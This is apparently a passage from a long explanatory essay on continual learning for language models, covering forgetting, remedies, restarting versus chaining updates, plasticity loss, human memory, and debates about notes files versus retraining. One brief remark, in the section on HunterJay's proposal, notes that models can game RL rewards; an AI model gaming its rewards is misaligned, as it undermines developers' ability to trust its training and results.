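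The result without an adapter is harder to interpret. The large model started at about 57%, so a final score of 7.3% suggests that training itself broke down. A learning rate that suits an adapter can be too high for training all the weights, which could explain part of the collapse. Other models in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* learned with RL and did not break down this way.

Forgetting may depend on how much an update changes the model's behaviour on old inputs, which would explain these results. Learning from its own attempts keeps the model close to where it started. The changes that remain do less harm if the model is large, if an adapter restricts them, and if the new tasks resemble the old ones, as most of the robot tasks did. MRCL is a harder test because its tasks differ widely and require large improvements. No study has varied all these conditions together, so this explanation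 is plausible but unproven.

On this account, Composer should keep its coding skills fairly well because it is large, learns from nearly on-policy data and does similar work every day. But Cursor trains all of Composer's weights, and the model would be more likely to lose abilities that its users rarely need.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old material into each update so that the loss measures old abilities too. Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-weight model on general text and then on maths. Replay almost eliminated forgetting, especially when they penalised changes in the model's predictions on the old text instead of training it to predict that text again. Adding one batch of old text for every batch of new text roughly doubles the computation per step, but replay makes it safe to use a higher learning rate, which can shorten the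 whole run.

Developers may not have the original data, particularly if they started from someone else's model. Marek and colleagues had the model write its own replay material instead. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker for the beginning of a text, and it produced texts such as the opening of a medical trial report, a fairy tale and a Python program. Penalising changes on this material almost eliminated forgetting while the model learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

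Self-generated replay can protect only what the model still knows and is likely to write about. If an ability disappears in the tenth update, the model can't produce good examples of it for the eleventh. A developer could generate the examples with an older checkpoint instead, but that checkpoint would lack whatever the model has learned since.

Replay also can't add capacity to a full network. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, and it could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without that loss.

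Several other remedies need no old data. Prashant and colleagues compared them by teaching Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. The last column shows the average change on four general benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
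| Low-rank adapter | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| Penalty for moving any weight | 83.5% | −5.4 |
| Averaging the old and new weights | 82.5% | −15.7 |
| FINCH, a variable learning rate | 83.3% | +0.1 |

A lower learning rate prevents damage mostly because the model learns less in an ordinary amount of training. Marek and colleagues found that a model trained at a learning rate ten times lower could still reach the same result, but needed about ten times as many steps. Below a certain point, lowering the rate further also stopped reducing forgetting.

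FINCH limits the damage per step by dividing the learning rate by the square root of the loss, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. The learning rate rises as the material becomes familiar. Across three kinds of task and two models, this reduced forgetting by an average of 93% while matching ordinary fine-tuning on the new material, and it added almost no computation. The experiments covered single rounds of supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the benefit lasts through a long series of updates or carries over to RL.

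Adapters have a less consistent record. An adapter nearly eliminated forgetting in the robot models but helped only a little with the invented authors. In Marek and colleagues' maths experiment, an adapter learned less than full training and forgot more, although every method used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the adapter. An adapter limits the form of a change regardless of how the change affects old abilities. But a developer can undo the damage by removing the adapter, unless they have merged it into the original weights.

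Sparse memory fine-tuning restricts the change differently, by updating only the memory slots that matter for the new material and that other text seldom uses. It requires a model with a large bank of these slots, of which each input uses only a few. A developer has to build this memory into the model, so the method is not easy to add to an existing training run.

Another approach protects the weights that earlier tasks relied on. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, estimates how sensitive old behaviour is to each weight and penalises changes to the more sensitive weights more heavily. In one set of robot tasks, it reduced the final success rate from 81.2% to 66.1%, because there was almost no forgetting to prevent and the penalty only hindered learning.

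CPO, Luo and colleagues' method, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the assumption that these are the important ones. This needs little extra computing. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped, so the choice of weights matters. But the protected set grows with every task, so although the model could still learn well after five tasks, it might have few weights left to change freely after several hundred.

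### Continuing from the last version or starting again

A developer can run a long series of updates in two ways. In a chain, each version starts from the previous one and trains on the latest batch:

θₖ = U(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

Alternatively, every version can start from one fixed base, θ₀, and train on everything collected so far:

θₖ = U(θ₀, D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ)

Chaining requires much less training than restarting. Over 360 daily updates, a chain trains on 360 daily batches, while restarting every day trains on 64,980. A developer could also chain from day to day and restart once every 30 days, training on 2,688 batches in total.

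Small changes can add up over a chain of updates. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and every update raises it by a tenth of a percentage point. Each update has a KL divergence of only a few millionths from the version before. After 400 updates, the probability is 90% and the divergence from the original is 0.37. A KL penalty that always uses the previous checkpoint as its reference would barely limit this drift. A penalty that uses the original model would limit it, but would also hold back everything useful the model had learned since.

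Restarting prevents this build-up because each version comes from a single training run on the same base model. It also lets a developer leave out a bad batch or the data of a user who has withdrawn permission, both of which would keep influencing later versions if each update built on the last.

Live RL is hard to restart. The user reactions that Cursor collected last month were to the outputs of last month's checkpoint, so they are off-policy for a model starting again from the base, and Cursor can't ask those users to react again. RL environments don't have this problem, because the new model can practise in them again.

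The latest model in the chain could write examples of what it has learned, and the base model could be trained on those instead of repeating every live update. *RL's Razor* found that supervised fine-tuning on answers from an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL itself. If that holds for longer series of updates, restarting from the base this way could keep most of what the chain had learned.

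No study appears to have directly compared chaining and restarting over a long series of language-model updates. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who compared training on robot tasks in sequence with training on all of them together from the same starting model.

| Set of robot tasks | Success in sequence | Success together | Unpractised tasks, in sequence | Unpractised tasks, together |
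|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 81.2% | 85.8% | 57.1% | 51.2% |
| Different objects | 93.2% | 95.7% | 25.4% | 27.6% |
| Long tasks | 89.8% | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.2% |

Joint training was slightly better than sequential training on the practised tasks, but Hu and colleagues closed the largest gaps by giving the sequential models more practice on their weakest task. Neither method was consistently better on unpractised tasks. Training on a short series of similar tasks one after another therefore loses little performance, but the comparison can't show what would happen after hundreds of updates on varied work.

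Cursor seems to have started each five-hour update from the previous one but gone back to the Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5. Starting each named release from a common base would limit how many updates could accumulate in a row.

### Losing the ability to learn

A model can also lose plasticity, meaning it becomes worse at learning new things even if it remembers the old ones. Researchers have known about this in neural networks for more than twenty years. Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024 by demonstrating it in modern networks, mostly on image tasks. It tended to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks.

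The best evidence in language models comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese would be new to the model in every test.

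At first, knowing more languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. Larger models declined later, though doubling a model's size less than doubled the delay. Restarting the optimiser (the part of the training program that tracks recent changes) before each language didn't prevent the decline, so the cause is probably in the weights.

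The same loss of learning ability appeared when the models trained on all the languages mixed together. Mixing old material into each update may therefore prevent forgetting without preserving the ability to learn. Restarting from a base model that still learns well would keep the loss from accumulating, as long as each run stayed short. However, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) presents evidence that too much pretraining on ordinary web text can make a base model perform worse after fine-tuning.

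It is hard to say what this means for a large commercial model. The 48 cycles amount to 384 training periods, about as many as Cursor would complete in 80 days at one every five hours. The experiment and Cursor both use billions of tokens per period. But Composer 2.5 has over 3,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment, and a model learns far less from each token in RL than in next-token training. Both differences should delay any loss of plasticity, perhaps well beyond the model's useful life.

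### The missing long experiments

Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from very short series of tasks. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* trained on one new task, MRCL has five, and the longest robot run had 30. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran hundreds of training periods, but they used small models and next-token training, and they tested learning speed rather than memory.

Kongsilp's year-long simulation with true outcomes is a partial exception, since the shopping model ended the year scoring about as well as similar models had after two weeks. But that was a single run on one narrow skill, and the exam didn't measure what else the model might have forgotten.

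A service that updates every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year. If each version lost 0.01 percentage points on some rarely used skill, the total loss would be about 17.5 points. A test with 1,000 questions can't register a change smaller than 0.1 points, so comparing neighbouring versions on one wouldn't reveal the loss. Losses might level off or cancel out instead of adding up, but experiments with one, five or even 30 updates are too short to show whether they do.

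## How people learn over a lifetime, and where retraining differs

Nobody has yet updated a large language model hundreds of times on varied work, but every adult brain has been through something similar. The brain changes with experience every day for decades, and people can still learn a new job at 50 without losing the ability to read. One explanation is that the brain stores new experience somewhere else before adding it to the network that holds its old knowledge.

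### Three kinds of storage

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, such as a phone number they have just heard. The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* puts its capacity at around ten items and compares it to a language model's context window, which can hold a million tokens.

The hippocampus, a curled structure deep in the brain, stores memories of new events quickly. Much of the early evidence came from a patient known as HM, after surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of the brain. In 1957 Scoville and Milner reported that he was as intelligent as before and remembered his more distant past. But he had forgotten much of the weeks and months before the operation, and he had great difficulty remembering anything that happened after it.

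The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, holds general knowledge and most long-established memories. It stores this knowledge in the connections of the same circuits that use it, much as a language model stores knowledge in its weights. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, suggest that every experience changes these connections slightly. The changes from one or two repetitions are too small for a person to recall an arbitrary pair of words, but over many repetitions they add up to a skill. Patients with damage like HM's can still learn to trace a figure they see in a mirror if they practise over several sessions.

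### Why the brain might need two learning systems

The theory of complementary learning systems explains this division as a way to avoid catastrophic forgetting. McClelland and colleagues argue that the neocortex must learn slowly, from a mix of new and old material, to find what experiences have in common without damaging old knowledge. A second system has to store the day's events until the neocortex can learn from them in this way.

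The hippocampus suits this job because only a small share of its neurons is active in any one situation. Two similar events therefore activate mostly different neurons, and storing one interferes little with the other. In rats exploring an eight-arm maze, a typical hippocampal neuron fires in one place, while a neuron in the neighbouring area that sends input to the hippocampus fires in many.

The hippocampus then trains the neocortex. When a stored pattern becomes active again, during reminiscence, rest or sleep, it reactivates the matching pattern in the neocortex, and the connections there change a little. Suppose each reactivation closes 2% of the gap between what the neocortex can reproduce and the full memory. After n reactivations, the neocortex can reproduce

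1 − 0.98ⁿ

of the memory, which is 2% after one, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. Whatever the reactivations have in common accumulates, while details that vary fade. McClelland and colleagues imagine somebody who heard Neil Armstrong's first words on the moon during a party for their grandfather's 70th birthday. If they later recall the words in many other settings, they will remember what Armstrong said long after they have forgotten where they were.

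### What has held up since 1995

There is good evidence that the hippocampus helps store new events quickly, and that damage to it harms recent memories more than old ones. Kim and Fanselow gave rats electric shocks in a particular cage, then damaged the hippocampus after different delays. Rats with damage within a day showed no sign of remembering the cage, but those with later damage remembered it much better. Something outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger in the meantime, because if the brain had made two copies at the start and both had only faded, the older memories would have been weaker. This strengthening takes days or weeks in rats, and in some severe human cases the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

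Recordings from animals also support replay. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes patterns of hippocampal activity that appear while an animal moves around and then repeat at higher speed while it rests or sleeps. It is harder to show that this replay trains the neocortex.

The neocortex can sometimes learn quickly, though. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* describes experiments in which rats learned which flavour of food was in which part of an arena. They could then quickly form lasting memories of new flavour-place pairs, but only if these were compatible with the pairs they already knew. People also remember new information better when it fits what they know. This resembles Prashant and colleagues' finding that a network can safely learn familiar material faster.

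Besides storing separate events, the hippocampus seems to be involved in learning how events relate to one another, which people can do within minutes, according to *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*. Some memories may always depend on the hippocampus, a possibility that *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* links to a rival account called multiple trace theory.

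*The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* goes further and argues that there is too little evidence for two systems that differ in speed or stability. A possible counterexample to the two-system view is that patients with damage around the hippocampus reportedly learned arbitrary associations quickly. *Decoding the Formation of New Semantics* presents this as a sign of fast learning in the neocortex, but notes that other researchers dispute the finding.

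The 1995 theory therefore seems roughly right but too strict. A retraining loop has a similar structure, with records of use as the fast store and training as the slow change. *Transformer* argues that language models can't learn continually without something that does the hippocampus's job. Notes files and stored records do part of that job, and self-distillation on past sessions is perhaps the closest thing to replay. But unlike a brain, which learns from its own hippocampus, a shared model trains on the records of everyone who uses it.

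### Learning a new game in 15 minutes

Video games allow a direct comparison between people and learning algorithms, because both can start a game they have never played and be scored the same way. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited 127 people online to each play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. The players were told only which keys they could use. The study compared them with DDQN, a reinforcement-learning system that started with no knowledge of any game.

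People did better than random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, they reached expert level within 15 minutes, where "expert" means the average score of a professional tester after two hours of practice. In every game, they took only minutes to beat the score that DDQN reached after 115 hours of play. In Frostbite and Venture, they also beat the score it reached after 920 hours.

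The comparison favours people in some ways. Tsividis and colleagues chose Frostbite and Venture because people were known to do better at them, although they balanced these with two games in which DDQN eventually did better. They also plotted each person's best score so far, which is easier to raise than an average. And DDQN had to learn to interpret images, while the players already had decades of visual experience. These advantages come nowhere near explaining the difference between a few minutes and hundreds of hours, but they do make the exact ratio meaningless.

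Tsividis and colleagues then changed what people knew before playing Frostbite, a game with ice floes, fish, birds and an igloo.

| Before or during the first game | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 356 |
| Fish and birds blurred into plain shapes | 417 |
| Player reads the instruction manual | 1,848 |
| Player watches someone else play for 86 seconds | 1,144 |

The difference between ordinary and blurred play could easily be chance, so knowing about real fish and birds seems to have helped very little. More general expectations matter a great deal. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), players took about 2 minutes to finish a normal game and over 20 minutes when the designers removed some of the cues that prior knowledge depends on. The important expectations included that objects matter and that similar-looking things behave alike.

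Reading the manual made players' first scores five times as high. A player who reads that fish are worth points doesn't have to discover it by trial and error, and one who watches a good player sees which moves work. DDQN could neither read the manual nor watch another player, since it learned only from the screen and the score.

### Counting imagined games

EfficientZero, the game-playing system that Patel cites as a precedent for practice in simulation, seems to close the gap. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, trained it on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play in each, the same amount of practice the human tester had. They measured the results with

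(system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so 0% means random play and 100% matches the tester. EfficientZero's median was 109% and its mean was 194%. The mean is misleading because a few games dominate it. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 against the tester's 30.5, which comes to more than 1,400%. It beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games. In Frostbite it scored 296 after its two hours, no better than the 356 that people averaged in their first game.

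The system learns to predict what will happen in the game and uses these predictions to try out moves in its head, so to speak. Each time it considers a position, it simulates 50 moves. During training it also returns to positions from its past play and searches them again with its latest network. Ye and colleagues ran 120,000 training steps with 256 stretches of past play in each. If the system searched once for each stretch, it simulated

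120,000 × 256 × 50 ≈ 1.5 billion

moves, compared with 100,000 real ones. That is about 15,000 imagined moves for every real move, and at the normal speed of the game they would take more than three years to play.

EfficientZero learned a typical game from this set about as efficiently as a person if we count only real experience, but much less efficiently if we count all its practice, including imagined play. Which count matters depends on what is scarce. If real attempts wear out a robot or annoy a customer, reducing them justifies a lot of computing. *Misc questions about EfficientZero*, a forum discussion, reports that one training run takes seven hours on four GPUs. But a comparison of how much a machine and a person get from each experience has to include the machine's three years of imagined play. People also imagine and replay experiences, sometimes without noticing, but nobody knows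 how much, so we can't count their practice as completely.

Both counts are well below those of some earlier systems. Agent57 was the first system to beat average human performance in all 57 games of a standard Atari set, according to *GDI* (2021). It used 100 billion frames, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 52.7 years of continuous play.

Much of EfficientZero's success comes from a richer training signal. After each real move, it compares the state it predicted with the state that followed, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from rather than a single score. Without this comparison, its median score fell from 109% to 34%.

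### Six differences

For a person at work and a shared model that a developer retrains every few hours or days, the main differences are these.

| | Person | Frequent small retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Experience needed | Sometimes a single event | Usually hundreds to millions of attempts or reactions |
| Who chooses what to learn | Largely the person | The developer |
| Feedback | Explanations, examples, other people's reactions, results | Mostly scores, sometimes with written comments |
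| Delay before the lesson takes hold | Seconds, though it may take years to become independent of the hippocampus | Hours to months |
| Who learns it | One person | Every copy of the model |
| Forgetting | Usually gradual | Can be sudden, and can affect unrelated skills |

The difference in the second row may be the hardest to change. A person who doesn't understand something can ask, look it up or practise it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. In a retraining loop, the developer's staff and software do both.

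The choice of examples matters to people as well. *Shared Sensitivity to Data Distribution during Learning in Humans and Transformer Networks* (Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) reports that people and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are both sensitive to how their training data is distributed, including how varied the examples are and how often each one recurs. For example, a trainee who handles 50 different invoices gets different data from one who handles the same five invoices ten times each. People can often correct a poor selection by looking for cases they haven't seen, whereas a model in a retraining loop depends on someone else to notice what is missing.

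Forgetting in people is slow and often useful, because it mostly affects knowledge they no longer need. Transformer gives the example of its own writer, who passed calculus 12 years ago and would fail it today. A model, however, can lose a skill that a customer will need tomorrow, because training gives no signal that the skill still matters unless someone tests for it.

### Learning a company's unwritten rules

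Imagine a company that sells ovens and refrigerators to restaurants. Its stock system runs two days behind, and although nobody has written this down, experienced staff know to phone the warehouse before they promise a delivery date.

On her second day, a new employee sees an oven listed as in stock and promises it to a customer for Friday. The warehouse manager tells her that the oven was sold on Monday and that the stock system is slow to show sales. She learns from this one mistake to phone the warehouse before promising a delivery. Because she knows the reason for the rule, she can apply it to spare parts too, and she can drop it if the company installs a better system. That afternoon she asks a colleague what else people usually get wrong. Six months later she phones the warehouse out of habit, though she may no longer remember the oven.

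Now suppose a shared model drafts the same email. The user sees that the oven is in stock and sends the draft unchanged, so the developer's software records a success. The problem emerges the next day in a phone call that the software doesn't record, so the model is rewarded for the mistake.

If the user knows the rule and rewrites the email, the record at least contains the right lesson. But suppose 10,000 companies use the model and 9,900 of them have accurate stock figures. Their users want a delivery date in the first email, so 99% of the reactions favour promising one. The update makes the model better for most users and worse for this company. Training more often wouldn't help, because every batch would contain the same majority.

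Shared retraining could still teach a model to ask how a new company sets its delivery dates, because many companies have some unwritten rule about them, even if the rules differ. The model would then start each job like an experienced newcomer who knows which questions to ask, but it would still have to store that company's answer somewhere.

A company adapter would avoid the averaging, but if the situation comes up three times a week, the company would produce only about 150 examples a year, some of them misleading. A notes file needs one line telling the model to phone the warehouse first, and the line takes effect in the next session. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a similar example, a note that a company prefers to communicate in German, and points out that good notes are difficult to write because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know. The model might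 write down the rule without the reason, and later copies would keep phoning the warehouse after the company had replaced its stock system.

The employee learned through explanation, memory of one event and gradual habit together, and she directed the process herself. The machine has a version of each, but they are in different places and different people control them. Whether a machine needs to learn this way to do the job well is a separate dispute.

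### Is pretraining more like evolution?

One objection to these comparisons is that a newborn baby is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a neural network starts with random weights. If evolution doesn't count as part of a person's experience, perhaps pretraining shouldn't count as part of a model's. Only what the model learns after pretraining would then correspond to what a person learns over a lifetime.

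Tsividis and colleagues cite research on infants to argue that people have "start-up software", meaning early expectations about objects, physics and other people's behaviour. DDQN and EfficientZero started without these expectations, so the Atari results partly compare a prepared learner with an unprepared one. The experiments on adult players can't show how much of this preparation was inherited, because the players could also have learned it in childhood.

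Pretraining differs from evolution in what it passes on. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of at most two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes in total. Composer 2.5's 1.04 trillion weights would take up about two terabytes at 16 bits each, nearly 3,000 times as much. Nobody inherits French vocabulary or the rules of accounting, both of which a language model learns in pretraining. Evolution provides the brain's structure, drives and ways of learning, while most of the equivalents in a machine come from the engineers who design the network and its training method. The genome's small size shows that people must learn most of their factual knowledge during their lives, though inheritance can still be important because a small amount of information can have large effects. Pretraining therefore gives a model some of what evolution gives people and much of what people learn in childhood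 and at school.

The objection also has little force in the oven example, because neither learner starts from nothing. The employee has an education, and the model has its pretraining, which covers more text than she could read in many lifetimes. The comparison is between how much further experience each one needs from the first day at work. With the warehouse manager's remark in its context, a capable model may apply the rule as quickly as the employee does. The two differ greatly in how much experience they need to retain the rule once the remark is gone.

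*Prosaic Continual Learning* instead compares evolution to the release of new model generations, because adults gain knowledge but don't become more intelligent, and human intelligence changes significantly only through natural selection. New models arrive every few months, which is far faster than human evolution. A new model can also take over its predecessor's notes and train on its predecessor's records of past work, whereas children don't inherit their parents' memories.

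### Where the machine has the advantage

Anything one copy of a model learns can be passed on to every other copy. If a government changes a tax rule, a firm with 2,000 accountants has to teach it to each of them, which takes 2,000 hours of staff time if each needs an hour of training. A developer can train the rule into the model's shared weights once. Copies can also pool their experience of rare events. An accountant might see a certain kind of fraud once in a career, while a model used by thousands of firms could learn from hundreds of cases. However, mistakes also spread to every copy, whereas a thousand people are less likely to share exactly the same misunderstanding.

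A developer can also undo an update completely by going back to the previous checkpoint, which people can't do. An employee who hears a false rumour that a colleague steals may still be suspicious of him after learning the truth. But going back also removes every good lesson learned since that checkpoint, unless the developer can train the good ones again.

A developer can also isolate the effect of a lesson by running regression tests on copies of the model from before and after the update. An employer can't rerun a new employee's second day without the conversation in the warehouse to see what else that conversation changed.

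## Whether frequent retraining can replace learning on the job

The employee who learned to phone the warehouse remembered both the rule and the reason for it. A company using a language model would have to keep the rule in a notes file and rely on the developer to improve the model's general skill. Some writers think dividing the learning this way is good enough, and that something equivalent to continual learning will arrive without a theoretical breakthrough. Others think it leaves out the kind of learning that makes employees valuable.

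### Notes for the workplace, new versions for skill

In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the forum writer HunterJay argues for dividing learning between written notes and new model versions. When a model finishes a task, it writes short notes that every later session loads, and longer documents that a session can look up when needed. These hold knowledge specific to the workplace. General ability improves when the developer releases a new version, which continues to use the old version's notes.

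The plan works only if the notes don't fill the context window before the next version arrives. HunterJay imagines a window of 1 million tokens, with half of it reserved for the current task. The model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, so the space lasts for

(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

The next version then rewrites the notes more compactly and may have a larger window, which perhaps makes room for another 50 days of notes. HunterJay made up these numbers and considers them close to a worst case, because most notes could be pointers to documents. At 1,000 tokens a day, the same space would last 500 days.

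Real model versions arrive at roughly this pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported its successor, Fable 5.2, on 10 November, 70 days later. A model writing 10,000 tokens of notes a day would have run out of room about three weeks before then, while one writing 5,000 would still have had space.

Because good notes are hard to write, HunterJay suggests training this skill directly with RL. The model would complete a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would then attempt another task with those notes in its input. The reward would be based on both results, with a penalty for the length of the notes. About 89% of the follow-up tasks would resemble the first, 10% would be unrelated and 1% would be identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply.

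HunterJay has not tested this scheme. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* agrees that RL could in principle teach a model to keep learning, but warns that RL is expensive and that developers lack open-ended environments whose rewards a model can't game.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is even less worried about the problem. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people can't resist. He expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. This is only a forecast about scaling, whereas parts of HunterJay's argument could be tested.

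### What changes as the interval shrinks

HunterJay goes further in a footnote, arguing that if the time between versions falls from 50 days to a day or an hour, and the notes become denser, the process becomes "functionally identical to continual learning". HunterJay compares this process with a hypothetical system that does learn by changing its weights. That system might keep new experience in a short-term store, train the useful lessons into a copy of itself every hour, and then switch to the copy. A user might not be able to tell the two systems apart.

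However, the two systems put different things into the weights. Only the second trains on lessons from the previous hour's work. HunterJay confirms in reply to a reader that the first system's notes and documents stay out of the training, so each new version improves for reasons unrelated to the workplace. Releasing one every hour would improve the model's general skill, but the company's rules would still be in the notes.

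Releasing versions more often wouldn't shorten the notes either. Suppose a new version comes out every 50 days and can rewrite the notes it inherits in half the space. The notes would eventually swing between 500,000 tokens just after a release and 1 million just before the next, so the context window would have to grow. If the developer instead releases a version every hour, and the 1,200 versions in 50 days together achieve the same halving, each one shortens the notes by about 0.06%. The notes then settle at around 720,000 tokens, which is much the same amount of text without the rise and fall.

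Retraining more often only shortens the delay before users get an improvement. For rapid releases to match learning on the job, the developer would also have to train on what happened in each workplace, using a method that can learn from very little data. Those are the hard parts of continual learning, and the second system in the footnote is assumed to do both.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes a fictional model called Agent-2 that its developer updates every day. Kokotajlo explains the idea in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an essay Patel published in June 2025. The developer adds another fine-tuning run every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. Kokotajlo calls this a "janky unprincipled solution", and the scenario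 treats it as a step towards continual learning that better methods replace within months.

Daily retraining would suit an AI company that uses its own model for research. Thousands of copies would work in one organisation, so the shared weights could hold only that organisation's habits. A 30-person firm that rents the same model would get only what was useful to all customers.

### Patel's dilemma

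In December 2025, Patel argued that developers' spending counts against the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. By AGI he means something like AI that can automate 95% of knowledge work. Developers pay heavily to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel says this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not near if they won't.

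Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, and that human workers are valuable because nobody has to do this for them.

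Training in advance can still help a good learner, as it does people. Mowshowitz points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and that in many jobs a new employee makes no profit for the employer for years. A model could learn Excel before release and a firm's spreadsheets afterwards, just as a medical student learns anatomy before starting work and the hospital's routines afterwards. Patel accepts that it makes sense to build in skill with common tools once, so his argument rests on the skills specific to each company, which he thinks people underestimate.

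Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose response Mowshowitz also reproduces, questions the other half of the dilemma. He agrees with much of Patel's June essay, and at the time he too expected AI to transform the world around 2032. But he thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. Machines judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each update. Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree, and machines are improving on both.

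He also expects developers to work around poor sample efficiency before they fix it. They can build many RL environments and use a lot of compute where feedback is scarce. They can also train on far more data than any person sees, because one training run serves every copy of the model. He therefore expects AI systems to automate AI research before they learn as efficiently as the best human learners.

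Greenblatt supports this with a rough calculation. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, about 3,300 times as many. If a machine could match human sample efficiency with only as much computing as a brain, developers would already have enough computing to make it vastly superhuman. He therefore reasons that for some time machines must either learn less from each experience than people do or use more computing to learn from it.

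Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give machines that ability. He compares the plan to a shop that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. But inventors often build things that can do what they can't, as when people who were slow at arithmetic built calculators. His better point is that developers still pay to teach models to make PowerPoint slides, which automating AI research doesn't require. But developers may just want to sell a model that makes good slides this year.

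Greenblatt's answer works best for skills that many customers need, since these justify the cost of building an environment. No developer will build one by hand for a single laboratory's slides. For small customers, he suggests letting the AI run the training loop itself. He thinks simple fine-tuning and a little RL would probably handle the podcast-editing tasks that Patel complains about, but that companies haven't made this easy to use.

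If so, the macrophage task might be one of the easier cases. A laboratory that has classified dots for years could have thousands of labelled slides, and an automated loop could train a small adapter on them overnight. Tasks that leave no such records, or that change before enough records exist, are harder.

### Knowledge that belongs to one workplace

In 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued that a model needs to know how a particular organisation fits together, how to work with the people there and what tends to go wrong, and that this information "simply can't be stuffed into a shared training run". He also did not think a longer context was enough, because working memory grows with every token and people get better at their jobs by compressing experience into intuition. He had not yet seen any deployed model learn different things for different users.

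Patel often compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. One student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next, who has never played, reads the notes and tries. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play. Mowshowitz replies that a developer can send in the same student as many times as necessary, with hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions and the freedom to build tools. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

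Both have a point, because some knowledge is easier to write down than other knowledge. A note can convey almost all of an instruction like "Phone the warehouse before promising a date", but very little of how to play the saxophone. The writing style Patel tries to teach a language model when they work on essays together falls between the two. The model's first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites the paragraphs himself. After about four paragraphs the model starts to make good suggestions, but it loses what it learned about his style when the session ends. Mowshowitz suggests saving a set of such corrections and loading them at the start of every session. This seems likely to work, since the model could already learn the style from a few examples.

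The better a model keeps notes, the more fully they can answer nathom's objection that retraining doesn't teach it the current state of its job. People can recall events in order and remember important ones in more detail. A notes file can imitate this with dates and links to fuller documents, as long as the model recognised at the time what would matter later.

A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests a middle option between weights shared by everyone and weights for each individual. A legal AI company could fine-tune a general model for law and then for the law of each country. A large firm could train that version further on its own work, and then again for each department. At every level, the training would draw on more experience than one person can supply. The reader thinks companies rarely do this because general models improve so quickly that it is hardly worth the effort.

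Frequent retraining would make this arrangement harder to maintain. A department's adapter is trained to work with a particular set of shared weights, and if the developer updates those weights every five hours, they change about 34 times a week. Each change is small, so an adapter might keep working for a while, but the supplier would have to keep checking or leave its customers on an older version of the model. HunterJay raises a similar worry about any customer with its own weights, which would need retraining whenever a new model came out, whereas notes carry over without any training.

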